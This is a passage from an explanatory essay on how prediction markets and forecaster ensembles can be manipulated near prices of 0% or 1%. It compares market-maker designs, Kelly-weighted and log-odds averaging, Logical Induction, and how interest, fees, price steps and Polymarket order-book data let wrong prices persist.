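Each dollar spent on YES adds one NO contract to the pool, so raising the price costs as many dollars as v increases. With b at 100, raising the price from 0.1% to 1% increases v from 3.16 to 10.05 and so costs $6.89. Lowering it from 1% back to 0.1% costs the increase in u, from 994.99 to 3,160.70, or about $2,166.

*An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets* (Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2023) proves that constant-function market makers, which include constant-product pools, are equivalent to markets with a cost function, and therefore to scoring rules. Under the scoring rule for a constant-product pool, the penalty is b times the square root of the forecast odds against the outcome that occurred. If a forecaster gives an accident a 0.1% chance and it happens, the penalty is 31.6b, compared with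 6.9b under the logarithmic rule.

| With b at 100 | Quadratic | LMSR | Constant-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts per percentage point at 50% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Contracts per percentage point at 1% | 4 | 101 | 508 |
| Outlay, 0.1% to 1% | $0.02 | $0.90 | $6.89 |
| Average loss if 0.1% is true | $0.02 | $0.67 | $4.71 |
| Outlay, 1% to 0.1% | $3.58 | $230.26 | $2,165.71 |
| Average loss if 1% is true | $0.02 | $1.41 | $14.84 |
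| Limit on sponsor's loss, opening at 50% | $50.00 | $69.31 | $100.00 |

The constant-product design looks best in this table partly because its sponsor risks the most. Chen and Pennock proved that among market makers with the same limit on the sponsor's loss, none can be deeper than another at every price. If all three sponsors risk $100, raising the price from 0.1% to 1% costs 4 cents under the quadratic rule, $1.31 under the LMSR and $6.89 with the constant-product pool. The order reverses at 50%, where moving the price by one percentage point takes about 8, 6 and 4 contracts respectively. Depth at 50% matters little for a contract whose price will stay near zero, so the constant-product pool is the best of the three for that contract, although causing a false alarm still costs less than $7.

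Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026), in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, argue that limiting the total subsidy does not determine how it is spread across prices, so some price ranges may get almost none. They look for designs in which informed traders take the same fraction of the pool's value per unit of new information at every price. Which design achieves this depends on how probabilities move. The constant-product market maker does so if evidence arrives in small, steady steps on the log-odds scale. Under the same assumption, an LMSR pays out about a third as much per dollar of pool value at 0.1% as at 50%. Their analysis covers only prices that move continuously, so it does not apply to a sudden jump, such as one caused by the discovery of a cracked valve.

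### Raising b

In the LMSR, doubling b doubles the outlay, the manipulator's average loss, the corrector's expected profit and the limit on the sponsor's loss. The sponsor loses at most b ln(1/p₀) if the event happens and at most b ln(1/(1 − p₀)) if it does not, where p₀ is the opening price. Opening at 50% limits the loss to b ln 2 either way, or $69.31 with b at 100. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) proves that the loss can come arbitrarily close to that limit but never reaches it.

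Opening the accident contract at 50% would waste the subsidy, though. The first trader to lower the price to 0.1% would make $69.21 if there were no accident, which is nearly the whole subsidy, for information everybody already had. Opening at 0.1% avoids this but exposes the sponsor to a loss of $691 if the accident happens. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, recommends opening at the sponsor's own best estimate, p₀. The sponsor's expected loss is then at most b times the entropy of that estimate, −p₀ ln p₀ − (1 − p₀) ln(1 − p₀). At p₀ = 0.1% and b = 100, this bound is 79 cents.

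A sponsor could try to make a false alarm unprofitable for the contractor. If the contractor stands to make $1 million from selling the precautions, a false alarm has to cost him at least that much, which requires b to be about 110 million. If the market opens at 0.1%, the sponsor's expected loss would be at most about $870,000, but an accident could cost the sponsor $763 million on top of the $1 billion in damage, which few sponsors could cover without insurance.

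A market this deep would also be hard for the engineer who has seen the cracked valve to move. If she believes the true probability is 5%, moving the price there would cost her $5.6 million. With $10,000 of savings, she could move it only from 0.1% to 0.109%, a change nobody would notice. By her estimate, her contracts would be worth nearly $480,000 on average, so she would have a strong reason to look for richer backers, but the committee would get its warning only if she found them in time.

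If the sponsor's budget is fixed, an opening price near zero instead forces b down. Suppose the sponsor can lose no more than $100 and opens the LMSR at 0.1%. Then b is only 14.5, and raising the price to 1% costs 13 cents. The same move costs 22 cents in an ordinary constant-product pool, but part of the sponsor's $100 sits outside the pool as leftover NO contracts. Shabashev describes a variant on Manifold, a play-money platform, that adjusts the formula to the opening probability so that the whole subsidy goes into the pool. If a market opens at 1%, someone hiding a risk needs $886 to lower the price to 0.1% under this variant, compared with $218 in the ordinary pool and $50 under the LMSR. Raising a false alarm by moving the price from 0.1% to 1% costs only a cent more than in the ordinary pool.

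Sponsors can sometimes get more depth for their money by linking related contracts. Moshrefi and colleagues studied parlays, which pay only if several events all happen and so often have low prices. A sponsor who gives each parlay its own LMSR pays for the same information many times. When they replayed Kalshi's trades on 83 basketball games, separate markets lost $174,050, while a design that passed information from simple contracts to combined ones earned $31 with the same b. The links would also carry false information, so a contractor who raised the accident price would raise the price of every combined contract that included the accident.

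### Price floors

An operator can set a price floor, f, and refuse any trade that would take the YES price below it. On an LMSR, lowering the price from p then costs at most b ln(p/f), and the floor limits how badly a manipulator can understate a risk. It also limits the reward for correcting the price. If the true probability is 1% and b is 100, a trader who corrects a price of 0.01% can expect to earn $3.62, but with a floor at 0.1% the most the trader can expect is $1.41.

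A floor does not prevent false alarms, and one set just below the alarm threshold makes them cheaper. With a floor of 0.9%, the contractor would need only 10 cents to raise the price to 1%, because honest traders could never have brought it down to 0.1%. The floor should therefore be far below any threshold that triggers a decision. Even then, a price at the floor means only that the probability is at or below the floor. If the floor were 0.1%, the committee could not see a risk rise from 0.001% to 0.05%.

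Price floors and matching ceilings save the sponsor of an LMSR very little. If the market opens at 50% and prices must stay between 1% and 99%, the sponsor's maximum loss falls from $69.31 to $68.31. In a constant-product pool, it falls from $100 to about $90.

Limiting the range of prices at which the market maker supplies liquidity is a riskier measure. Manifold (2022) drafted, but had not yet built, a design that would let people who fund a market choose the range of probabilities their money covers. They could then avoid losses when news sends the price to 0 or 1. But if they all withdrew from prices below 2%, the first trader to move the price between 0.1% and 1% could do so for free, because there would be nothing to trade against.

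## How far one trader can sway a budget-weighted ensemble

When a sponsor runs an automated market maker, the market maker's formula determines the cost of moving the price. When traders bet only against one another, the cost depends on how much money the others have and how much of it they will stake. An operator might run a trader ensemble this way, giving each forecasting program a budget to bet on one question after another and letting it keep what it wins. The programs with the most money then have the most influence on the price, whatever the purpose of their bets.

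### The price that Kelly bettors set

The mathematics is simplest if every trader follows the Kelly rule, staking the fraction of their wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth after the bet. Suppose the price is m and a trader believes the probability is p.

- If p is above m, the trader spends a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of his wealth on YES.
- If p is below m, he spends a fraction (m − p)/m of it on NO.

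A trader who is certain of an accident stakes everything on YES, and one who agrees with the price stakes nothing.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out the price that results. A YES contract costs m, so a buyer with wealth w gets w(p − m)/(m(1 − m)) contracts. A NO contract costs 1 − m, so a buyer of NO gets w(m − p)/(m(1 − m)). The denominators are the same, and every YES contract needs a matching NO contract. The price therefore settles where the total of w(p − m) among buyers of YES equals the total of w(m − p) among buyers of NO. If each w is a share of the total wealth, this gives

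m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

The price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. The derivation assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price and do not revise their beliefs when they see the price.

### What 1% of the wealth can do

Suppose 100 traders have $10 each. Ninety-nine of them honestly estimate a 0.1% chance of an accident at the plant, and the contractor controls the other one. If his trader bets as if the accident were certain, the price becomes 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 1.1%, and the committee buys his precautions.

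Suppose the honest traders all put the probability of an accident at 1%, and the plant's owner controls the last trader. If her trader bets as if an accident were impossible, the price falls only to 0.99%. To bring it down to 0.1%, she would need 90% of all the money. In general, if the other traders agree on a probability s, a trader with a share w of the wealth can raise the price by at most w(1 − s) and lower it by at most ws. These limits apply to any trader that cannot borrow, whether or not it follows the Kelly rule, because they are the price changes that result when it spends its whole budget on one side.

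The owner needs less of the wealth when the price is already close to the committee's threshold. If the honest traders say 1.1%, she needs just over 9% of the wealth to bring the price below 1%. As under the LMSR, the asymmetry reverses for prices near one.

Even these figures assume that honest traders bet very heavily against the manipulation. To bring the price from 0.1% to exactly 1%, the contractor's trader spends $9 of its $10, and the other traders stake $891 of their $990 to win that $9. Many gamblers prefer fractional Kelly betting, staking only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that each trader's weight in the average is then their wealth multiplied by that fraction. If the 99 honest traders stake a fifth of the Kelly amount and the contractor's trader stakes all of it, the contractor's 1% of the wealth raises the price to 4.9%.

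Fractional Kelly betting is equivalent to full Kelly betting by someone who mixes his own belief with the market price. Deferring to the price in this way is usually wise. In the online contest ProbabilitySports, the plain average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. But each honest trader who defers to the price gives a manipulator more control over it.

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* derives the same relationship for a single rich trader with a fixed belief, with the error in the price equal to that trader's share of the money times the error in the belief. In simulations with 100 other traders, someone who overvalued a 50% contract by 10 percentage points needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error. By the formula, that share produces an error of four points, but the contractor needs less than one point. The simulated traders' private signals also had a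 standard deviation of about 22 points, which is far too much noise for them to tell 0.1% from 1%.

### Averaging log-odds instead

An operator who collects forecasts directly can average their log-odds instead of their probabilities. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, compare the two methods when one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 50%. The plain average is about 25%, and the log-odds average is about 3%. Forecasters are calibrated if, for example, events they call 0.1% likely happen 0.1% of the time. If both are calibrated, the lower figure makes sense because the first forecaster must have strong evidence, while the second may have none. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites evidence that log-odds averaging typically does better than plain averaging on real data.

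The method fails if anyone reports zero, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. The average is then zero, however small that forecaster's weight and whatever the others report. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect and points out that plain averaging gives nobody a veto. The owner could hide the risk with one report of 0%, and the contractor could set off the alarm with one report of 100%.

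The operator can remove the veto by refusing extreme reports. The table shows what share of the total weight a manipulator needs if all the other forecasters agree on the starting probability.

| Move | Plain average | Log-odds average, any report allowed | Log-odds average, reports limited to 0.01%–99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9% | almost none | 14% |
| 1% to 0.1% | 90% | almost none | 50% |

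With limits on reports, log-odds averaging makes a false alarm much harder to cause but a real danger easier to hide. It also weakens honest warnings. In the earlier example, one model's forecast of 5% pushed the plain average, but not the log-odds average, past the committee's threshold. A committee that fears a missed disaster more than a wasted $10 million should prefer the plain average, even though the contractor can exploit it.

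Some markets produce a log-odds average even though no operator chose that rule. Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues (2014), in *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets*, studied traders whose appetite for risk does not depend on their wealth. When such traders use an LMSR, the final price is a log-odds average in which the opening price counts as one more participant and each trader's weight is proportional to his tolerance for risk. A manipulator may not mind losing money, which would give him a large weight, although in practice his budget would limit him.

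### How settlement moves wealth

A manipulator in a Kelly market loses influence as his bets lose money. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that when a trader assigns an event probability p and the market price is m, his wealth is multiplied by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it does not. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities by the same factors, so if we treat a trader's share of the wealth as the prior probability that his beliefs are right, his share after settlement is the posterior probability. The price on the next question is therefore the forecast of a Bayesian who started with those weights and saw the outcome.

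This leads to a guarantee about the price's accuracy. Let L be the price's total logarithmic penalty over a series of questions, and let Lᵢ be the total penalty of trader i, who started with a share wᵢ of the wealth. Multiplying the factors together shows that trader i ends with a share of wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ). Nobody can own more than all of the money, so

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

Over any number of questions, the price's total penalty exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is that trader's starting share of the total budget. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the forecasts and the outcomes. With 100 traders who start with equal budgets, the bound is ln(100) ≈ 4.6.

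An excess penalty of up to 4.6 allows large errors on rare events. If the best trader puts the probability of an accident at 1%, the price is 0.1%, and the accident happens, the excess penalty is 2.3, so the bound allows two such accidents. It would also allow about 500 false alarms, because if the true probability is 0.1% and the price is 1%, each question without an accident adds only 0.009 to the excess. The contractor's own losses would stop him much sooner. With 1% of the wealth, he can push the price from 0.1% to 1% once, and with 10% he can do it eleven times in a row before he runs short of money. If each false alarm leads to $10 million of precautions, eleven would still lead to $110 million of spending.

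Log-odds averaging has no comparable guarantee against an adversary. Neyman and Roughgarden describe a forecaster with at least half of the weight who reports an extremely small probability for an event that then happens, which gives the average a penalty too large for any later choice of weights to offset. They do prove that, for calibrated forecasters, the average's excess penalty over the best fixed weights grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of questions. This guarantee still holds if forecasters understate probabilities by no more than some fixed factor. An owner who reports 0.1% instead of 1% can meet that condition, but not one who reports zero.

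### How slowly rare events expose a liar

Suppose a long series of independent questions each concern an accident with a true probability of 1%. An honest trader forecasts 1%, and the owner's trader always forecasts 0.1%. Each question without an accident raises the owner's trader's wealth by 0.9% relative to the honest trader's, and each accident cuts it to a tenth. The honest trader's average gain per question, measured in the natural logarithm of relative wealth, is the KL divergence between the two forecasts, or 0.0141. A tenfold lead requires a gain of 2.30, which takes the honest trader about 164 questions on average.

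| Correct forecast | Wrong forecast | Questions needed for a tenfold lead, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 4 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 164 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 342 |

The two forecasts are the same distance apart in log-odds in every row. The number of questions differs because most questions about rare events resolve the same way and provide almost no information.

Outcomes also vary widely around the average. There is a 19% chance that 164 questions will pass without an accident, which would leave the owner's dishonest trader 4.4 times as rich as the honest trader if they started equal. There is only a 49% chance that the honest trader will have a tenfold lead by then. If the ensemble gets one such question a year, reaching that point takes 164 years. The owner's trader isn't exposed until an accident happens, and its forecasts were hiding the risk of that accident.

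An ensemble of honest traders also learns slowly. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors, each with a fixed belief drawn at random between 0 and 1. After an event had happened in 10 of 15 trials, traders who put its probability at about two-thirds held most of the wealth, as Bayes' rule implies. By the same mathematics, if wealth starts evenly spread over all beliefs, the price of an accident after n questions without one is 1/(n + 2), so it takes 98 questions to reach 1% and 998 to reach 0.1%.

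With fractional Kelly bettors, the market price may never settle on an event's true frequency. When the simulated traders staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price followed a running frequency in which each outcome counted for 4% less than the one after it. Those weights add up to about 25 questions, too few to measure the frequency of an event that happens once in 100.

Turnover among traders makes the problem worse. In the economic model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), old traders die and new ones replace them, so money does not end up with the people whose beliefs are most accurate. Traders who are currently right die before they can profit, which leaves those who were right in the past to set the price. An operator who replaces the models in an ensemble every few months would create the same problem for questions where it takes hundreds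 of outcomes to show which models are accurate.

### Earning influence and spending it

A patient manipulator can keep its influence by betting honestly on other questions. If the true probability is 1%, betting as if it were 0.1% costs the owner's trader at most about 1.4% of its wealth per question on average. Betting as if the probability were 55%, when that is correct and the price is 50%, earns about 0.5%, so three such questions make up for the loss from one lie about the plant.

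Budgets still limit the total harm a trader can do. Abernethy and colleagues prove that in an LMSR-like market, a trader can increase the price's total logarithmic penalty over all questions by at most his starting budget, in units where b is 1. Within that limit, he can still cause a long series of the 90-cent false alarms described earlier. Honest traders expect to make money by their own estimates, so their budgets should eventually stop constraining them.

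Splitting a budget among several accounts does not help a manipulator in a Kelly market, since ten traders with 0.1% of the wealth each have the same weight as one with 1%. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* proves that two traders with the same beliefs can likewise move an LMSR price as far as one trader with their combined budget. But if an operator gives every newcomer a free budget, a manipulator can gain influence by opening more accounts.

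*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) analyzes this problem for websites that predict what users will like from other people's ratings. The method tracks how much each rater has improved past predictions. It then limits the rater's influence on the next item so that the harm he could do never exceeds the good he has already done plus a small allowance. An attacker with up to n fake identities can do at most c damage in total. But the system also discards some information from each honest rater, in an amount that grows with log(n/c). Resnick and Sami prove that any method with the same protection must also lose information at this rate, and that no useful system can withstand an unlimited number of fake identities.

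Their limit applies to the total damage, so it does not protect any single item. A program that had earned influence on a thousand ordinary questions could use all of it on the accident contract. The engineer, who joins with one urgent warning and no track record, would have almost no influence.

### An ensemble of every possible trader

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an ensemble of every trading strategy a computer can run efficiently. Its contracts are on mathematical statements, such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and each pays $1 if the statement is true. Every day, a separate process adds newly proved statements to a list, and the market sets a new price for each statement. The aim is to assign sensible probabilities to statements long before anyone proves or disproves them.

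Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable strategy can exploit them. A strategy is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings have no upper limit over time but never fall below some fixed loss. The possible values on a given day are those the holdings would have in each "world", meaning each assignment of true and false to statements that the proofs so far have not ruled out. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a strategy could exploit the market by buying one contract every day. It would risk a limited amount until the proof appeared and gain 50 cents a day from then on.

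Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce such prices by combining trading strategies with limited budgets. Their algorithm numbers all the efficient strategies k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and includes each one once with every whole-dollar budget b. It shrinks any trade that could lose more than b in some world that is still possible, then multiplies the trades by 2^(−k−b), so strategies further down the list count for less. The scaled budgets add up to $2, which is the most the whole ensemble can lose.

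On day n, a market maker searches for prices at which the ensemble's combined trades cannot gain more than 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Such prices always exist because strategies must respond to prices continuously, without jumping from buying to selling. The ensemble's total gain therefore stays below $1. No single strategy can exploit the prices, because its scaled-down copy would then bring the ensemble unlimited gains.

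The proof doesn't require the strategies to be honest. An operator could add a manipulator with a budget of a billion dollars and the prices would still satisfy the criterion, because subtracting a billion dollars from unlimited gains leaves unlimited gains. The construction also sets a price of exactly zero for any statement that no strategy is trading on that day, so a price of zero may only reflect that no strategy has assessed the statement.

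In the long run, however, the price of a statement cannot tend to 0 unless the statement can be disproved, or to 1 unless it can be proved. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism. To see why it holds, suppose a strategy has $1 to spend on a statement that cannot be disproved. It buys one contract when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on, halving the threshold each time. If the price tended to 0, the strategy would collect an unlimited number of contracts for no more than $1. Because the statement could never be ruled out, every contract might pay $1, so the strategy would exploit the market.

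This strategy is ideal for correcting prices that are too low, but it never has to be paid, because the definition of exploitation counts gains in worlds that remain possible. A human trader who buys YES on an accident needs the accident to happen. He would also get nothing from contracts on untaken actions, because they never settle.

By a further theorem, the price of a statement that cannot be disproved tends to at least C × 2^(−κ), where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the statement and C is a fixed positive number. When κ is 20, 2^(−κ) is about one in a million. Because this bound is so low and C is unspecified, a committee cannot use it to tell whether a risk is 0.1% or 1%.

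The criterion also permits any error that lasts for a limited time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that someone could change all the prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting every price to zero on day 23, and the market would still satisfy the criterion. The theory's guarantees therefore don't rule out a manipulator who needs a false price only until the committee has met. The committee also has no general way to calculate how long to wait for a reliable price. Even for provable statements, no computer program can calculate, for every statement and margin of error, a day after which the price will stay within that margin of $1.

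## Why wrong prices near zero or one can go uncorrected

Correctors can profit from a false price, but near zero or one the profit may be smaller than what their money could earn elsewhere. Suppose the contractor has raised the accident contract from 0.1% to 1% on an LMSR with b at 100. A corrector who moves the price back has to put up about $230 and, by the formulas given earlier, can expect to gain $0.67, or 0.29%. A savings account that pays 4% a year would earn as much in 27 days. The first contracts in the trade return more than the last, so a partial correction may still be worthwhile. But even the first return only 0.9%, which the account would earn in 83 days.

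### The price of an impossible event

A trader correcting the price cannot avoid this by putting up less money. Kalshi's clearing house, Kalshi Klear, offers only fully collateralized clearing, so a trader who buys NO at 99 cents must pay the full 99 cents upfront.

Let p be the true probability, r the interest rate available elsewhere, and t the number of years until the contract settles. For a trader who holds to settlement and cares only about the average gain,

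- buying NO pays only if the YES price is above 1 − (1 − p)/(1 + rt);
- buying YES pays only if the YES price is below p/(1 + rt).

Between these two prices, nobody gains by correcting. The table shows the range for an interest rate of 4%.

| Time to settlement | Uncorrected range if 0.1% is true | Uncorrected range if 50% is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.10 to 0.18 cents | 49.96 to 50.04 cents |
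| 1 month | 0.10 to 0.43 cents | 49.8 to 50.2 cents |
| 3 months | 0.10 to 1.09 cents | 49.5 to 50.5 cents |
| 1 year | 0.10 to 3.94 cents | 48.1 to 51.9 cents |

The range is equally wide at every probability, about 3.8 cents for a one-year contract. An error of that size hardly matters at 50 cents, but a one-year contract on an impossible event can stay at 3.8 cents. The committee would see a price above its 1% threshold and buy the precautions. Near one, the range extends downwards, so a contract on a safeguard that is certain to hold could trade at 96.2 cents.

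Interest lets a wrong price last once someone has caused it. The contractor could cause one by offering to buy YES at slightly more than 1 cent. If the contract had more than about three months left, traders who intended to hold to settlement would have no reason to sell to him.

Forgone interest does almost nothing to deter traders from correcting a price that is too low, even if the plant's owner wants it to stay there, because buying YES ties up so little money. A hidden risk could still stay underpriced if the disaster were so large that the winners could not enjoy their winnings, because few people would then buy YES at any price.

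Correctors can also sell before settlement. If they expect the contractor to stop buying after the committee meets next week, a gain of 0.9% in a week is very attractive. But they can collect it only if another trader buys their NO contracts at a higher price, and an obscure market may not have such a trader.

### A contract on the Second Coming

In 2025, Polymarket opened a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025) reports that traders wagered more than $100,000 in the first three days and that the price reached 5% before stabilizing at 3%. A trader betting on NO could have won about $13,000, a return of about 1%, but only by locking up more than $1 million until the end of the year.

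A commenter on the essay calculated that buying NO at 97.3 cents with nine months to go would return 3.6% a year if NO won. One-year US Treasury bills paid about 4.0%. Interest alone could therefore explain why NO traded below a dollar, even if every trader put the probability of YES at zero.

Interest doesn't explain why anyone bought YES. The essay considers sincere belief, jokes and bets on a wrong ruling, but favors a Polymarket trader's theory that holders of NO might later want cash for more exciting markets that year and have to buy YES to exit their positions. Someone who bought YES at 3 cents might then be able to sell it to them at 6. According to another commenter, a well-known trader who knew the largest YES holders confirmed that this was part of their reasoning.

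The same thing had already happened in the 2024 US presidential election. A week before the vote, Kamala Harris traded at about 0.3 cents in safe Republican states such as Kentucky. On election day, her price there rose to about 1.5 cents because holders of NO sold to free up money for other election bets. The essay puts her chance of winning Kentucky at 0.1%. An observer who read the price as a probability would have seen her chance rise fivefold with no news and no manipulator. With only hours left, lost interest at 4% a year could explain an error of only about a hundredth of a cent, so cash on the platform must have been worth much more than 4% a year. Moving new money onto Polymarket took days and required cryptocurrency, and the platform was closed to Americans.

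In June of that campaign, the Democrats had traded at 6.5 cents in Kentucky, although the essay's estimate of their chance was about 1%. Traders were passing up a fairly safe return of 16% a year. One commenter concluded that any variation of less than four percentage points on Polymarket is noise. Four points is close to the width of the one-year range in the table. The commenter's rule is reasonable for distant settlement dates but too pessimistic for contracts that settle within a week.

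Some buyers of YES may not have wanted the contract. According to Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*, the platform pays makers for balanced offers close to the midpoint. A commenter on the essay added that when the midpoint is below 10 cents or above 90, makers must post offers on both sides to qualify. A maker who is sure that an event is impossible may therefore offer to buy YES, and an observer could mistake that offer for evidence that the maker thinks the event could happen.

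### Fees, price steps, rulings and limits

Fees are a small obstacle on the large platforms, because they shrink along with the price. Kalshi's general formula, which Kalshi filed with the CFTC, charges a taker

0.07 × C × P × (1 − P)

for C contracts at price P, rounded up to the next cent, with no fee at settlement. A corrector who buys 100 NO contracts at 99 cents pays 7 cents and stands to win $1. Rounding matters only for tiny trades: on a single contract, the fee would be a full cent, the most the corrector could win. Where makers pay a fee, the rate is a quarter of the taker's. On a 50,000-contract order in River Markets' *Kalshi Fees*, a taker paid $598 and a maker would have paid $155.

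Polymarket used the same formula with rates of 0.04 for politics, 0.05 for most other subjects and 0.07 for cryptocurrency, until a revision scheduled for November 20, 2026. It charged no fees to makers or on geopolitical markets.

Flat fees distort prices far more near zero. Whelan (2023), in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, modeled traders whose beliefs are right on average and who pay a fixed fee per contract. Anyone whose belief lies within the fee of the current price stays out, so the people with the most accurate beliefs do not trade. With a 1-cent fee, a trader who believes the probability is 0.1% would not correct a price of 1%. In Whelan's calculations, a flat 1-cent fee pulled the lowest prices about 15% below the true probability, compared with about 3% under Kalshi's formula. Kalshi used to charge makers in some markets a flat quarter of a cent,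 which InGame notes was a quarter of the stake for someone buying at 1 cent. Kalshi has since replaced it with a fee that varies with the price.

The smallest price step can matter more than the fee. Kalshi lists a standard step of 1 cent, with steps of 0.1 cents below 10 cents in some markets. With the standard step, a contract with a true probability of 0.1% cannot trade at the right price. Sellers can offer it at 1 cent without finding buyers. The last trade, if there was one, will show 1% or more. If the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.9%, the displayed price might not change.

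Traders who correct prices also have to allow for a wrong ruling. The contract pays on the platform's ruling, so if an accident has a 0.1% chance of happening and the platform has a 0.5% chance of ruling for YES without one, the correct price is 0.6%. The essay on the Second Coming market argued that the chance of a wrong ruling was far below 3%, because the damage to Polymarket's reputation would be severe. A commenter replied that the platform had already ruled wrongly in markets worth millions of dollars, which made money held there riskier than a government bond. The platform might also fail or have its assets frozen. A 1% chance of losing everything on deposit would raise the highest price that traders would leave uncorrected, for a one-year contract on an impossible event, from 3.8 cents to 4.8 cents.

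The next table adds these obstacles one at a time for a one-year contract with a true probability of 0.1%. It shows the lowest YES price at which a trader correcting the price breaks even by buying NO. The last column assumes the platform pays 3.5% interest on open positions.

| Obstacle added | No interest on positions | 3.5% interest on positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 cents | 0.1 cents |
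| The money could earn 4% elsewhere | 3.9 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Kalshi's taker fee | 4.2 cents | 0.6 cents |
| A 0.5% chance of a wrong ruling for YES | 4.7 cents | 1.2 cents |
| Price steps of 1 cent | 5 cents | 2 cents |

Most of the error comes from traders' money being locked up until the contract settles, if positions earn no interest. When the market does pay interest, the error comes mostly from the assumed chance of a wrong ruling and the minimum price step, and the contract can still trade above the committee's threshold.

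Position limits can stop even a corrector who would make money. Kalshi's *Rulebook Amendment Regarding Position Limits* (2023) describes an earlier rule that capped every contract at $25,000 per member. If such a cap applies to the money each side puts up, it favors the cheaper side. The contractor could buy 2.5 million YES contracts at 1 cent, and 99 correctors, each at the limit, would be needed to sell them to him. A cap on the number of contracts would treat the two sides equally. In a later filing, Kalshi (2024) moved to position accountability, under which a trader with a large position may have to answer the exchange's questions. This removes a fixed barrier for both wealthy correctors and wealthy manipulators.

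Some traders who could correct the price will also want more than a fair average return. *How to Interpret Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* lists risk aversion as one reason that small errors persist. Another reason is that a trader may lose the bet just when the loss would hurt most. People who live near the plant, for example, would be foolish to bet their savings on its safety.

### Spreads and depth on Polymarket

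The best evidence on whether order books are nearly empty at extreme prices comes from Dubach (2026). *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* combines records of Polymarket's waiting offers from February to April 2026 with its public record of trades. It covers 600 markets: the 100 with the most money traded over four weeks, and 500 drawn at random from those with at least 100 trades.

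The median spread was 18% of the midpoint between the best bid and ask in markets below 10 cents, and 4% in markets between 40 and 60 cents. Spreads did not fall steadily as prices rose, since the 21 markets between 30 and 40 cents had a median of 26%. Dubach suggests that spreads are wide below 10 cents because market makers want compensation for the risk of holding contracts on unlikely events.

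A simpler explanation is that the typical spread below 10 cents appears to have been a single price step of 1 cent. The median spread there, 18.18%, is exactly 1 cent at a midpoint of 5.5 cents, and the quartiles, 11.76% and 40%, are exactly 1 cent at midpoints of 8.5 and 2.5 cents. Near 50 cents, the typical spread of 4% is 2 cents, so the typical spread below 10 cents was narrower in cents. We cannot tell from these figures how wide a spread market makers would choose below 10 cents if the price step were smaller. Price steps do not explain the 26% median between 30 and 40 cents, which is a spread of about 9 cents.

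A 1-cent spread still affects YES and NO buyers very differently. If the best bid for YES is 5 cents and the best ask is 6, a trader who buys YES and immediately sells it loses a sixth of the purchase price. A trader who does the same with NO buys at 95 cents and sells at 94, losing only about 1%, but that cent is a fifth of the most the trader could have gained by holding the contract.

Dubach measured depth by adding up the ten best price levels on each side and found that it was greater at extreme prices, which counts against the assumption that such markets are always thin. With trading volume, category, the market's age and the time left held constant, depth rose almost exactly in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), with an estimated exponent of 1.02. This implies about 27 times as much depth at 1% as at 50%. The depth of an LMSR, counted in contracts, is also proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)).

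Whether this makes a false alarm expensive depends on the unit, which the study does not state. Polymarket's data feed lists the quantity waiting at each price, so the figures are probably numbers of contracts. In that case, emptying the order book near zero would require the contractor to buy 27 times as many YES contracts as near 50%, but at a fiftieth of the price, so it would cost only about half as much. The owner, who must buy NO at about 99 cents, would need about 100 times as much money as the contractor for the same number of contracts. If the figures were in dollars, the contractor's costs would be much higher.

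The extra depth may also have little to do with informed traders correcting wrong prices. Dubach attributes it to mature markets whose prices have drifted towards the eventual answer, and some of it may come from market makers earning liquidity rewards. The median market had the equivalent of about 32 equal-sized makers, but a tenth of markets had the equivalent of eight or fewer.

The sample poorly represents markets on obscure disasters. Only 33 markets had average prices below 10 cents, only four averaged above 90 cents, and 58% of the sample concerned cryptocurrencies. A contract on a disaster at one plant might not attract 100 trades in its lifetime, let alone in four weeks.

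### When the order of trading decides the price

Simple traders can leave a price wrong even if correcting it costs them nothing. *When Do Markets with Simple Agents Fail?* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) studies traders who take turns against an automated market maker, each acting on a personal belief and the current price without considering what others will do later. The paper proves that changing the order in which these traders take part can make the price converge to an arbitrary value, which is then no useful guide to what they collectively believe. If the traders arrive at random, the price converges to the value predicted by the standard theory of prediction markets.

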